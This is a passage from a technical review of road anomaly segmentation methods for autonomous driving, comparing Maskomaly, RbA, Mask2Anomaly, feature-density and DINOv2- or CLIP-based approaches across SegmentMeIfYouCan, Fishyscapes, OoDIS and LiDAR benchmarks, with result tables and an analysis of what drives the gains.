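Contrastive learning matters for FPR95 mainly when the refinement mask is in use, although Rai and colleagues conclude more broadly that it is very important for that metric. Adding it to global attention lowers FPR95 by less than two points, while more than doubling AP (second and fifth rows). Without contrastive learning, the refinement mask raises FPR95 from 26.0% to 87.1%, probably because more than 5% of the unknown pixels lie in regions that the mask sets to zero. Training on pasted objects seems to keep the stuff masks off most unknown objects, so the refinement mask then removes mainly false alarms.

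Later work has kept this architecture. For example, *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) combines it with MaskCLIP, a model that links image regions to text.

### Maskomaly

Ackermann and Sakaridis use an existing Mask2Former without retraining it. Their method, *Maskomaly*, combines two scores. The *reject* score is high where no known-class mask claims a pixel:

$$o_{\text{reject}}(z) = \min_{n \in I}\big(1 - m_n(z)\max_k p_n(k)\big)$$

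Here $I$ is the set of queries that predict known classes. In the earlier example, the reject score is 0.03 for plain road, 0.96 for the crate that neither mask covers, and 0.07 for the crate inside the road mask. Where two known-class masks overlap, the method sets the score close to zero, so it no longer flags the kerb.

The *accept* score is meant to catch crates of the last kind. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that some queries produce masks that fit unknown objects, even though nobody trained them to do so. Mask2Former normally discards these masks because their class is "no object". Maskomaly keeps them as a set $A$ and computes

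$$o_{\text{accept}}(z) = \max_{n \in A}\, m_n(z)\, p_n(\text{no object})$$

The final score is a weighted average of reject (60%) and accept (40%). Suppose a query in $A$ covers the crate inside the road mask, with a membership of 0.9 for the crate's pixels and a "no object" probability of 90%. The crate's final score rises to about 0.37, while plain road stays at 0.02 unless such a query covers it too.

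Choosing the queries for $A$ requires labelled unknown objects, even though the paper describes the method as zero-shot. The class probabilities alone do not separate useful "no object" masks from noise. Ackermann and Sakaridis picked the queries whose masks overlapped by more than 25% on average with the unknown objects in the ten public SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images. They used the same images to find queries that cover ambiguous ground, and added those queries to the known-class set.

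On Road Anomaly, the reject score alone reached an AP of 45.3% and the accept score alone 46.0%. Combined, with the rule for overlaps, they reached 63.2%, and adding the ground queries raised this to 70.9%. On RoadAnomaly21, the reject score with the overlap rule had an AP of 58.4% and the complete method 93.4%. So much of Maskomaly's success depends on queries selected with ten labelled images from the same benchmark. It needed no other pictures of unknown objects, so it still used far fewer than outlier exposure does.

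Ackermann and Sakaridis also tested how sensitive the methods are to the choice of threshold. Their *maximal detection margin* is the longest range of thresholds between 0 and 1 over which F1 stays above a set level. For an F1 of 60% on Road Anomaly, the margin was 67.1% for Maskomaly and 25.2% for entropy maximisation, although entropy maximisation had the higher AP (79.7% against 70.9%). A wide margin makes a threshold easier to choose, but rescaling a method's scores can change the margin without improving its ranking of pixels.

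### Results with and without stand-ins

The table gives AP, FPR95 and average component F1 for SegmentMeIfYouCan, and AP and FPR95 for the hidden Fishyscapes tests. It also includes entropy maximisation, which scores single pixels, for comparison. The figures for that method are the ones Rai and colleagues list, and they put its component F1 a few points lower than the original benchmark paper does.

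| Method | Stand-ins | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 86.1 / 15.9 / 42.0 | 87.8 / 3.3 / 50.4 | – | – |
| EAM | No | 76.3 / 93.9 / – | 66.9 / 17.9 / – | 9.4 / 41.5 | 76.0 / 10.1 |
| Maskomaly | No | 93.4 / 6.9 / 49.9 | – | – | – |
| Entropy maximisation | Yes | 85.5 / 15.0 / 28.7 | 85.1 / 0.8 / 48.5 | 30.0 / 35.1 | 86.6 / 8.6 |
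| RbA | Yes | 90.9 / 11.6 / 46.8 | 91.8 / 0.5 / 60.9 | – | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7 / 14.6 / 48.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 / 69.8 | 46.0 / 4.4 | 95.2 / 0.8 |
| EAM | Yes | 93.8 / 4.1 / 60.9 | 92.9 / 0.5 / – | 63.5 / 39.2 | 93.6 / 1.2 |

Ackermann and Sakaridis list higher figures for RbA with stand-ins on RoadAnomaly21, with an AP of 94.5% and an FPR95 of 4.6%.

Component F1 provides the best evidence for judging whole regions. On RoadAnomaly21, Mask2Anomaly beats entropy maximisation by only about three points in AP but by 20 in component F1. On RoadObstacle21, it leads by eight points in AP and 21 in component F1. A method that marks whole objects and leaves fewer stray patches would be expected to show this pattern. A larger network can't explain the gains, since an ordinary Mask2Former with ResNet-50 has 44 million parameters and the network used for entropy maximisation has 137 million.

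However, masks alone do not produce this gain. The ordinary Mask2Former that Rai and colleagues tested had a component F1 of 15.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.8% on RoadObstacle21, where even softmax confidence scored higher.

The results without stand-ins are mixed. RbA slightly beats entropy maximisation in AP on both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets, although entropy maximisation trains on COCO images. EAM without stand-ins does much worse than RbA on both sets, and its AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is lower than Monte Carlo dropout's. With stand-ins and the extra street scenes, EAM has the highest AP in the table on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but its FPR95 is 39.2%, not far below softmax confidence's 44.8%. Mask2Anomaly has a much lower FPR95 there, but its AP is only about two points higher than PEBAL's and DenseHybrid's, which both score single pixels.

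RbA's AP of 70.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images should not be included in this comparison. Mask2Anomaly's AP fell from 69.4% on the validation images to 46.0% on the hidden test, and SynBoost, PEBAL and DenseHybrid also lost more than ten points. The hidden test seems harder, and teams had used the validation images to tune their methods.

### Unknown objects inside a known mask

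The argument for region-level scores depends on the assumption that known-class masks leave unknown objects uncovered. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, more than half of the unknown pixels lie inside a known-class mask. Grcić and colleagues found that almost all familiar pixels in the validation images had high membership in at least one mask. The unknown pixels fell into two groups, one with low membership in every mask and another with high membership in at least one.

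A region-level score finds the first group easily and may miss the second altogether. This would explain why EAM without stand-ins has an AP of 76.3% but an FPR95 of 93.9% on RoadAnomaly21. Grcić and colleagues report that EAM flags 20% of the normal pixels there when it catches 90% of the unknown ones. To catch the next 5% of unknown pixels, it has to flag another 74% of the normal ones, so the network must have been very confident about some parts of unknown objects. When a per-pixel network makes a mistake, it may still flag part of the object, but a mask-based network can assign the whole object to the wrong class.

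The failures that Nayal and colleagues describe fit this pattern, and they occurred even after training on stand-ins. RbA detected only parts of tractors and boats, which resemble cars and trucks. It mistook distant animals for pedestrians, which also have legs and are common in Cityscapes. It also labelled a toy car on the road as a real car with high confidence. Toy cars are among the obstacles in Lost and Found, so such mistakes may account for some of the unknown pixels inside known-class masks.

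Nayal and colleagues note that a small car in an image can be either a nearby toy or a distant real car, and that telling them apart may require depth or scale information. "Car" is arguably the right label for the toy, but a vehicle that mistakes it for a distant full-size car may not brake in time. The stereo method of Pinggera and colleagues measures depth directly, so it would distinguish the two cases.

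## What produces the gains: the score, the training data or the features?

Benchmarks rank complete systems, so a method's rank doesn't show which of its parts is responsible. RbA's high AP on Road Anomaly, for example, came mostly from its network, since MaxLogit scored almost as high with the same network.

A method may rank higher because of its anomaly score, its stand-ins, its region masks or a backbone pretrained on more images. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one part and keep the others fixed. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) made an early comparison of this kind, testing scores developed for whole images on two segmentation networks. The scores that worked best on pixels were not necessarily those that had worked best on whole images, so success in image classification is weak evidence that a score will work well on the road.

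### Outlier training on a fixed network

In the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, softmax confidence and entropy maximisation both used a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet38 backbone, so a better backbone cannot explain the difference in their results. Softmax confidence had an AP of 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, while entropy maximisation reached 85.5% and 85.1%. Entropy maximisation retrains the network on COCO images and scores pixels by entropy instead of the top probability, and either change could have contributed to the gains.

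Chan and colleagues report the missing intermediate step in their paper on entropy maximisation, but on different test images. The table shows AP and FPR95 in per cent for the same architecture.

| Score and training | Lost and Found test | Fishyscapes Static, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, before outlier training | 27 / 32 | 17 / 21 |
| Entropy, before outlier training | 46 / 35 | 28 / 18 |
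| Entropy, after outlier training | 76 / 9 | 81 / 5 |

Switching from maximum softmax to entropy adds 19 points of AP on Lost and Found and 11 on Static, and retraining adds another 30 and 53. Retraining also accounts for nearly all of the drop in FPR95. But this split depends on the order of the steps. The paper has no result for maximum softmax after retraining, and if its AP also rose to 76%, the choice of entropy would make no difference after retraining.

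The same training helped a weaker network, DualGCN, about half as much. Its AP rose by 15 points on Lost and Found and by 31 points on Static (from 7% to 38%). This suggests that outlier training works better on good features, but Chan and colleagues also trained DualGCN for more epochs and gave the stand-ins less weight. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout on the stronger architecture. There, dropout reached an AP of 55% on Lost and Found, twice that of maximum softmax, so a weaker backbone may well have lowered dropout's score in the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison.

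Training on stand-ins does not guarantee a good result. PEBAL also learns from COCO objects and used the WideResNet38 backbone in its paper, yet *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists it with an AP of 49.1% on RoadAnomaly21 and only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) gives PEBAL a similarly low 10.5% on the 30 public RoadObstacle21 images, compared with 43.4% for maximum softmax and 94.1% for entropy maximisation. One possible reason is that PEBAL's energy score, unlike entropy, depends on the overall level of the logits, which may also shift on an unfamiliar road surface.

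A better method can also make up for a weaker segmentation network. Image resynthesis, for example, used a weaker network than softmax confidence but had a higher AP on both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets. On the Lost and Found test, Chan and colleagues list an AP of 41% for resynthesis, compared with 27% for maximum softmax and 46% for plain entropy on the stronger network. Part of the lead over "confidence" in such comparisons therefore comes from measuring confidence by the top probability rather than by entropy.

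### Confidence scores on a mask-based network

*Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* compares several scores on a single mask-based network, Mask2Anomaly, which has a ResNet-50 backbone and was previously trained with pasted COCO objects as stand-ins for unknown obstacles. The table shows the paper's results on Road Anomaly, as AP and FPR95 in per cent, beside those that Jung and colleagues got from a per-pixel network trained without stand-ins.

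| Score | Per-pixel network, no stand-ins | Mask-based network, trained on stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 20.6 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 14.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 22.4 / 68.2 | 15.4 / 54.6 |
| MaxLogit | 24.4 / 64.9 | 79.7 / 13.4 |

Maximum softmax's AP is more than three times as high on the newer network, so its poor results in the early benchmarks were partly due to the networks it was used with. The networks in the two columns differ in architecture, backbone and outlier training, so the comparison can't show which of these raised the AP.

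Entropy has a lower AP on the mask-based network than on the older one, possibly because its class totals need not sum to one. If the researchers computed entropy directly from these totals, the rejected crate pixel in the earlier example would score about 0.20 and the ordinary kerb 0.70, so the kerb would look more anomalous. A score that works on one kind of network may therefore fail on another for reasons unrelated to unknown objects.

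The paper's results on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images are too odd to use. Every score has an AP between 0.4% and 1.5%. Mask2Anomaly's own score has 1.0%, whereas Rai and colleagues reported 69.0% for it on the same images without the refinement mask. The two papers' FPR95 values are close (21.8% and 24.1%), which suggests that the AP gap comes from a difference in the evaluation rather than a failure of the network.

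### Distances in feature space

If good features are the main cause, a score might work better by using them directly and ignoring the class probabilities. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes. Let $h_z$ be the features of pixel $z$ in the network's second-to-last layer, and let $\hat\mu^c$ and $\hat\Sigma^c$ be the mean and covariance of the features of class $c$ in the training images. The score is

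$$s_z(x) = \min_c \,(h_z - \hat\mu^c)^\top (\hat\Sigma^c)^{-1} (h_z - \hat\mu^c)$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 16. A pixel at (3, 0) scores 9, while a pixel at (0, 4) scores 1, although it is farther from the mean. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

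*Learned embedding density*, from Blum and colleagues, drops this assumption. It trains a *normalizing flow*, a network that turns features $h$ into a vector $\eta = g(h)$ of the same length, in such a way that the vectors from training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The transformation is reversible, so the density of the original features is

$$\log p(h) = \log p(\eta) + \log\left|\det \frac{dg}{dh}\right|$$

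The determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $h$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(h)$, which is high for features that were rare in training. The best version on the Fishyscapes sets with pasted objects computes this score at several layers, puts the values on a common scale and takes the lowest, so a pixel counts as unknown only if its features are unusual at every layer.

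Neither method retrains the segmentation network or needs stand-ins. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent. The hidden Fishyscapes results come from Blum and colleagues, and the rest come from Chan and colleagues.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Learned embedding density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static, hidden test | 12.9 / 39.8 | – | 62.1 / 17.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, hidden test | 1.8 / 44.8 | – | 4.3 / 47.2 |
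| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 5.6 / 40.5 | 32.9 / 8.7 | 8.9 / 42.2 |
| Lost and Found, reduced set | 30.1 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 12.9 | 61.7 / 10.4 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 20.0 / 87.0 | 37.5 / 70.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 20.9 / 13.1 | 0.8 / 46.4 |

Chan and colleagues tested maximum softmax and the Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of network, so the comparison between the two scores is fair. On the Fishyscapes validation images, the Mahalanobis distance has nearly six times the AP of softmax and the lowest FPR95 of all the methods they tested, including those trained on stand-ins. The network's features therefore held information about unknown objects that was missing from the top probability. The advantage almost disappears on RoadObstacle21, and the Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax on RoadAnomaly21.

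Learned embedding density shows the problem more clearly. Its AP is 61.7% on the reduced Lost and Found set but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, though both evaluate only the road area. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of road surfaces in RoadObstacle21, because methods that rely on the statistics of Cityscapes get worse when the scenes change. The density score measures how unusual a pixel's features are, and the features of gravel can be as unusual as those of a crate. At the most lenient overlap threshold, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles, compared with 133 for softmax confidence, but it also raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per image.

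The standardized max logit relies on class averages from Cityscapes and may have the same weakness. On the 30 public RoadObstacle21 images, Yan and Elger report an AP of 18.6% and an FPR95 of 91.3% for it, compared with 43.4% and 3.8% for maximum softmax. Results from so few images can be misleading, though, as the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax on these 30 but better on the full test.

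Blum and colleagues also measured density by *nearest neighbours*, comparing each pixel's features with the most similar ones stored from the training images. The flow beat this simpler method on all their sets, as they conclude, but only in versions that combine several layers. With a single layer, the flow had a lower AP than nearest neighbours on three of the four sets, for example 40.9% against 44.0% on Static. Combining layers seems to have helped more than using a flow to model the density.

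### Features from large pretrained networks

A backbone trained on many kinds of scene might represent gravel and asphalt as similar surfaces. A score computed from its features should then produce fewer false alarms on new roads. *DINOv2*, a widely used backbone of this kind, is a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled images.

*PixOOD*, a method that uses DINOv2, fits this expectation on roads. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an AP of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 0.3% for it on RoadObstacle21, where learned embedding density was barely above chance. Its AP on the reduced Lost and Found set is 85.1%, so the change of road that made learned embedding density fail has little effect on it. The two methods differ in more than their features, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to DINOv2.

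PixOOD performs much worse on the anomaly track. Its AP is 96.4% on Road Anomaly but 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, where its FPR95 is 54.3%. Because the two sets share many images, the difference must come mostly from the 68 new images in RoadAnomaly21 or from the revised labels. Mu and colleagues' LARAD also uses DINOv2 and reaches 96.6% on RoadAnomaly21, so methods with the same backbone can perform very differently.

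*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation* also tests the features more cleanly, because it varies the DINOv2 layer that supplies them while keeping the backbone and method the same. The choice of layer affected the results. Among the layers tested, layers 16 and 21 of the 24 gave the best results. Layers 1, 6 and 12 carried too little information about what objects are, and the last layer was less reliable than the two best.

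Other methods model the features differently. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) describes two. cDNP applies nearest neighbours to the features of modern segmentation networks. DOoD trains a small diffusion model on the features of known classes, so it doesn't have to generate a whole street scene. According to the paper, DOoD copes well with large changes of scene without training on unknown objects. If so, the 2019 density method's failure on new roads is not inherent to modelling features.

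Pretrained features also complicate the claim that a method uses no outlier data. A backbone trained on a huge, varied image collection has very probably learned from pictures of deer and crates. Nobody labeled these objects as unknown, but the features may still separate them from cars and people. In that case, pretraining gives the method some of the benefit that outlier exposure gets from COCO.

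### Three recent methods and their parts

*CLIP* is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that a picture and a matching description get similar features. Yan and Elger use it to check possible obstacles, without training anything themselves. They start from Maskomaly on a fixed Mask2Former network with a Swin-L backbone. The network's 20th query reliably marks the road. Their method traces the outline of that query's mask, fills it in, and treats any gaps in the original mask as possible obstacles.

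CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any description gets a confidence above 80%, the method discards the gap as a known object. Otherwise it gives those pixels an anomaly score of 0.99. An optional version adds general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". If the road mask covers an obstacle, there is no gap to check, so this step can't find it.

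Yan and Elger reran Maskomaly themselves, which makes the comparison in the table fairly direct. The entries are AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Validation images | Maskomaly | With road gaps and CLIP | With general descriptions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2 / 35.7 | 67.4 / 11.2 | 75.0 / 11.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 53.1 / 40.9 | 65.4 / 31.6 | 65.4 / 31.6 |
| RoadObstacle21, 30 images | 88.5 / 2.8 | 93.2 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 0.4 |
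| RoadAnomaly21, 10 images | 94.1 / 2.8 | 92.8 / 2.9 | 92.9 / 2.9 |
| Road Anomaly | 73.2 / 28.9 | 75.3 / 28.9 | 75.6 / 28.9 |

The 50-point gain on Fishyscapes Lost and Found required no change to the network and no outlier training. The gain is much smaller on Road Anomaly, where objects often stand off the road or fill much of the image. Yan and Elger do not test the road gaps without CLIP, so it is unclear how much the pretrained model contributes. Using the gaps to locate obstacles may have contributed more.

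*Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* uses only CLIP's text features. It derives one set of text features per class from 85 prompts containing the class names, then compares these with the image features at every pixel. It adds the resulting class scores to Mask2Anomaly's, which should raise confidence in known things such as trees and sky. On Road Anomaly, this raised AP from 79.7% to 82.5% and left FPR95 at 13.4%. Averaging the new score with the old one brought AP to 82.7%. On the validation images of both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, the complete method's figures match MaxLogit's to two decimal places, so the text features seem to have added nothing there.

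LARAD is trained more heavily. Mu and colleagues keep a segmentation network with a DINOv2 backbone fixed and add a branch with its own queries for unknown objects. A confidence score restricts these queries to the parts of the image where one minus the highest class total exceeds 0.1. The branch trains on pasted COCO objects, a set of realistic road anomalies called KITTI-AR, and *Logic-6K*. For Logic-6K, they moved objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road in more than 6,000 images. The objects match the scene in texture and lighting, so the branch has to learn to detect that they are in the wrong place.

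Mu and colleagues tested the parts on Road Anomaly:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 94.1 | 4.0 |
| Without the confidence map | 93.3 | 5.6 |
| Without the module that relates neighbouring patches | 92.3 | 6.1 |
| Without separate queries for unknown objects | 91.4 | 5.2 |
| Without Logic-6K | 92.1 | – |
| Without Logic-6K and KITTI-AR | 89.4 | – |

The two additional training sets add nearly five points of AP, more than any design choice. The confidence map adds less than one point. But every version in the table has the DINOv2 backbone and at least the COCO objects. Even the weakest version reaches 89.4%, above the 85.4% of RbA with stand-ins, so most of LARAD's performance comes from parts that all the versions share.

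### The highest published scores

The table below gives AP and FPR95, in per cent, for the SegmentMeIfYouCan test images with hidden labels. The first two rows come from Chan and colleagues, and the rest come from a July 2026 listing by Mu and colleagues. UEM is a likelihood-ratio method that uses DINOv2, and MultiShiftSeg aims to handle both changed scenes and unknown objects.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
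|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Entropy maximisation | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| UEM | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.1 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 |

LARAD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly21, but it leads UNO by only 0.3 points on 100 images, and UNO has the lower FPR95. On RoadObstacle21, MultiShiftSeg has the highest AP, and Mask2Anomaly, with a ResNet-50 backbone, beats LARAD by almost three points. A method can therefore score high on the obstacle track without a large pretrained backbone, and PixOOD's result shows that using one does not guarantee a high score on the anomaly track.

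These papers show no clear leader on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues list 93.6% for PixOOD and 77.8% for LARAD, but their table mixes results from two sets of images. The RbA figure comes from the validation images, and the Mask2Anomaly figure comes from the hidden test, which is usually much harder.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The existing comparisons each change one or two parts without controlling the others. A full test could use three backbones (WideResNet38, Swin-B and DINOv2), each with a per-pixel and a mask-based output. Researchers would train these six networks on the same street images, once with the same COCO stand-ins and once without. They would then compare maximum softmax, entropy, MaxLogit and the Mahalanobis distance on all twelve trained networks, plus RbA on the mask-based ones. Scoring would take little computation once the networks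 were trained. Most of the computation would go into repeating the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

The team would have to fix all settings before testing and use images with hidden labels. If maximum softmax on DINOv2 came close to the best systems without outlier training, the features would explain most of the gains. If every backbone needed outlier training to come that close, the training would explain them. The results might also show that the gain from one part depends on the others. Chan and colleagues' results suggest this, since outlier training improved the stronger of their two networks more.

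Even then, the backbones may have learned about the test objects during pretraining. To measure this effect, researchers could pretrain the same backbone twice, once on a full image collection and once on the same collection with all animals removed. They would also leave animals out of the stand-ins, then compare the two versions on the 59 images in RoadAnomaly21 whose only unknown objects are animals.

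## Do the gains hold on other roads, for small objects and in a vehicle?

The best systems now reach an AP of about 95% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets, with an FPR95 near 0.1% on RoadObstacle21. At that rate, roughly three of every four pixels flagged at 95% recall belong to an obstacle, compared with fewer than one in fifty for softmax confidence in 2021. An optimist can conclude that the problem is close to solved, because the organisers keep the test labels hidden, many roads in RoadObstacle21 look different from those in Cityscapes, and several quite different methods reach similar scores.

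A sceptic would answer that the two sets have only 427 images between them. Researchers have been able to see these images since 2021, and a method that does badly on them is less likely to be published. Over five years, this selection can leave the published methods fitted to the test, even if no team does anything wrong. If so, scores should drop when the objects, roads or sensors change.

### Small obstacles

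Chan and colleagues divided the labelled objects in each set into eight groups by size. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. For each group, they measured how much of the objects each method covered and how many objects it missed completely, flagging none of their pixels. Coverage rose with size on both sets, and complete misses were most common among the smallest objects.

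The benchmark also discards predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels, so even a perfect outline of the 18-pixel obstacle would be discarded. But this minimum explains few of the misses. Without it, entropy maximisation missed just as many obstacles at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (177 of 388), while its false alarms rose from 158 to 758.

The methods did far worse on the LiDAR-guided Small Obstacle set, where the objects are even smaller. (A LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses.) The set comes from India and has 491 test images with 1,203 labelled obstacles, which cover 0.03% of the image on average, compared with 0.10% in RoadObstacle21. Of the eight methods that Chan and colleagues tried, SynBoost had the highest AP, at 12.5%. Entropy maximisation reached 4.9% and softmax confidence 0.7%. A random score would get about 0.2%.

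At the lowest overlap threshold, SynBoost missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles (84%) and entropy maximisation missed 1,159. The figure for SynBoost comes from the table in Chan and colleagues' paper. They write 1,100 in the text, but the F1 of 14.9% in the same table row fits 1,009.

This dataset was designed to test cameras and LiDAR together, so its scenes were chosen to be hard for a camera, with dim light, blur and barely visible objects. Chan and colleagues conclude that it is less suitable for methods that use only a camera, which is a good reason not to rank those methods by it. But cars do drive in dim light, so the result is also an argument for a second sensor.

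### Other surfaces, weather and kinds of object

Chan and colleagues also split RoadObstacle21 by scene. The table gives AP in per cent for softmax confidence and the three strongest methods of 2021. The headline score excludes night and snowstorm images.

| Scene | Images | Maximum softmax | Road inpainting | SynBoost | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road | 40 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 77.1 |
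| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 89.3 | 96.9 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4 | 93.5 | 81.2 | 94.8 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 83.1 | 53.8 | 64.3 |
| Sun reflecting off wet road | 72 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Brick | 39 | 32.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| Night | 85 with snowstorm | 6.0 | 51.2 | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| Snowstorm | 85 with night | 1.6 | 55.3 | 46.4 | 30.5 |

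Obstacles probably make up a different share of the pixels in each group, so scores can be compared fairly within a row but only roughly between rows. No method leads in every row. Entropy maximisation has the highest AP on six of the seven surfaces in the main test, but it falls well behind inpainting on the motorway, where cars drive fastest. Its component F1 there is 35.1%, compared with 78.1% for inpainting.

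An unfamiliar surface is not always a problem. Entropy maximisation had its best result on gravel, even though Cityscapes has few gravel roads. The method's AP fell to 43.2% on wet roads with glare. Glare images make up over a fifth of the main test, so a newer system with an overall AP of 95% probably does better on them. The overall figure leaves out night and snowstorms, so it can't be used to infer an improvement in those conditions.

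The results by type of object are better evidence for the sceptic. On RoadAnomaly21, entropy maximisation had an AP of 92.2% on images with only animals, 79.0% on images with only unusual vehicles, and 51.6% on images with other things, such as tents and cones. Softmax confidence scored 25% to 30% on all three groups, so the last group does not seem much harder in itself. Entropy maximisation may do well on animals because the COCO objects it used as stand-ins included many of them. But the last group has only 11 images, and image resynthesis, which uses no stand-ins, also did worse on that group than on the other two.

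Scores also depend heavily on which few images a test contains. All eleven methods had a higher AP on the 30 public RoadObstacle21 images than on the 327 test images. Road inpainting fell from 90.4% to 52.6%, image resynthesis from 70.3% to 37.2% and entropy maximisation from 94.4% to 85.1%. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on the public images because they contain too few kinds of surface and obstacle. A sceptic can make the same objection to generalising from the 327 test images to all roads.

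### Finding separate objects

A map of anomalous pixels does not show how many objects there are or which pixels belong together. A car needs this information to predict that one sheep in a flock may walk left while the others stand still. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore relabelled RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found object by object. The test has 787 images, including the 85 taken at night or in snowstorms. RoadAnomaly21 went from 262 connected patches to 739 objects, partly because some images show several dozen sheep.

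The score is again called average precision, but it ranks predicted objects instead of pixels. Each prediction has an outline and a confidence. It counts as correct if its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold, and the final score is the average over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. All objects down to 10 pixels in size count equally. In this section, "object AP" means this score.

Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods:

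- *UGainS* finds suspicious regions with RbA, picks points in them and passes the points to Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines the object at a given point.
- *Mask2Anomaly* treats each connected patch of high scores as an object and removes patches that overlap with known classes.
- *U3HS* uses no stand-ins. It groups pixels in uncertain regions by features that it has learned to keep similar within an object.

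The table gives object AP in per cent. The last column counts a prediction as correct if its IoU exceeds 50%.

| Method | All objects | Under 1,000 pixels | 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | Over 10,000 pixels | All objects, IoU over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 25.2 | 8.5 | 34.4 | 17.4 | 42.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.7 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 24.3 |
| U3HS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On RoadObstacle21, Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 93.3% but an object AP of only 17.2%. Merging neighbouring objects can explain only a small part of this gap, since most of these scenes contain one or two objects. The night and snowstorm images, which are missing from the pixel score, explain some of it. The rest comes from small objects and imprecise outlines, which have little effect on pixel AP because large areas dominate it.

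The object score also penalizes small position errors more heavily when the object is small. If a method outlines a square of 10 × 10 pixels correctly but shifts it by two pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU falls to 47% and the object counts as missed. The same shift leaves a square of 100 × 100 pixels with an IoU of 92%. A car could brake for either detection, so the 8.5% for small objects understates how often UGainS detected that something was there.

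Scores were lower still on a version of the test that requires only boxes, where UGainS scored 11.1%. When UGainS could submit up to 100 boxes per image, it recalled 41.5% of the objects, averaged over the same ten thresholds. By December 2024, the top score on CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) leaderboard had risen to 36.2%, from an entry by Sadia Ilyas. Nekrasov and colleagues cite work by Ilyas and others which found that open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects described in words, clearly beat older methods on this task. The leaderboard does not list the entry's method, but it may well be a detector of this kind.

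### Laser scans from other places

Researchers can also test the sceptic's prediction with a different sensor. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a LiDAR and eight cameras on city and country roads. They recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, 51 for a hidden test set and 19 for a public validation set. Only two of these sequences, including one with a bucket on a highway, came from several hours of ordinary driving. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as a chair and a computer monitor on quiet roads.

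A scan has around 100,000 points, and typically a few dozen of them belong to an unknown object. The team chose objects that do not occur in the training data, even under the catch-all class. They then adapted five methods for camera images to *Mask4Former-3D*, a mask-based network for laser points.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer dataset that adds night, rain and snow. It has 12,661 frames from a LiDAR and six cameras. The scenes with unknown objects, such as ladders, backpacks and shopping carts, come from different places than the training scenes. The test set has 16 sequences, only two of them at night and two in snow. The main results pool all conditions, so they cannot separate the effect of weather from that of a new place.

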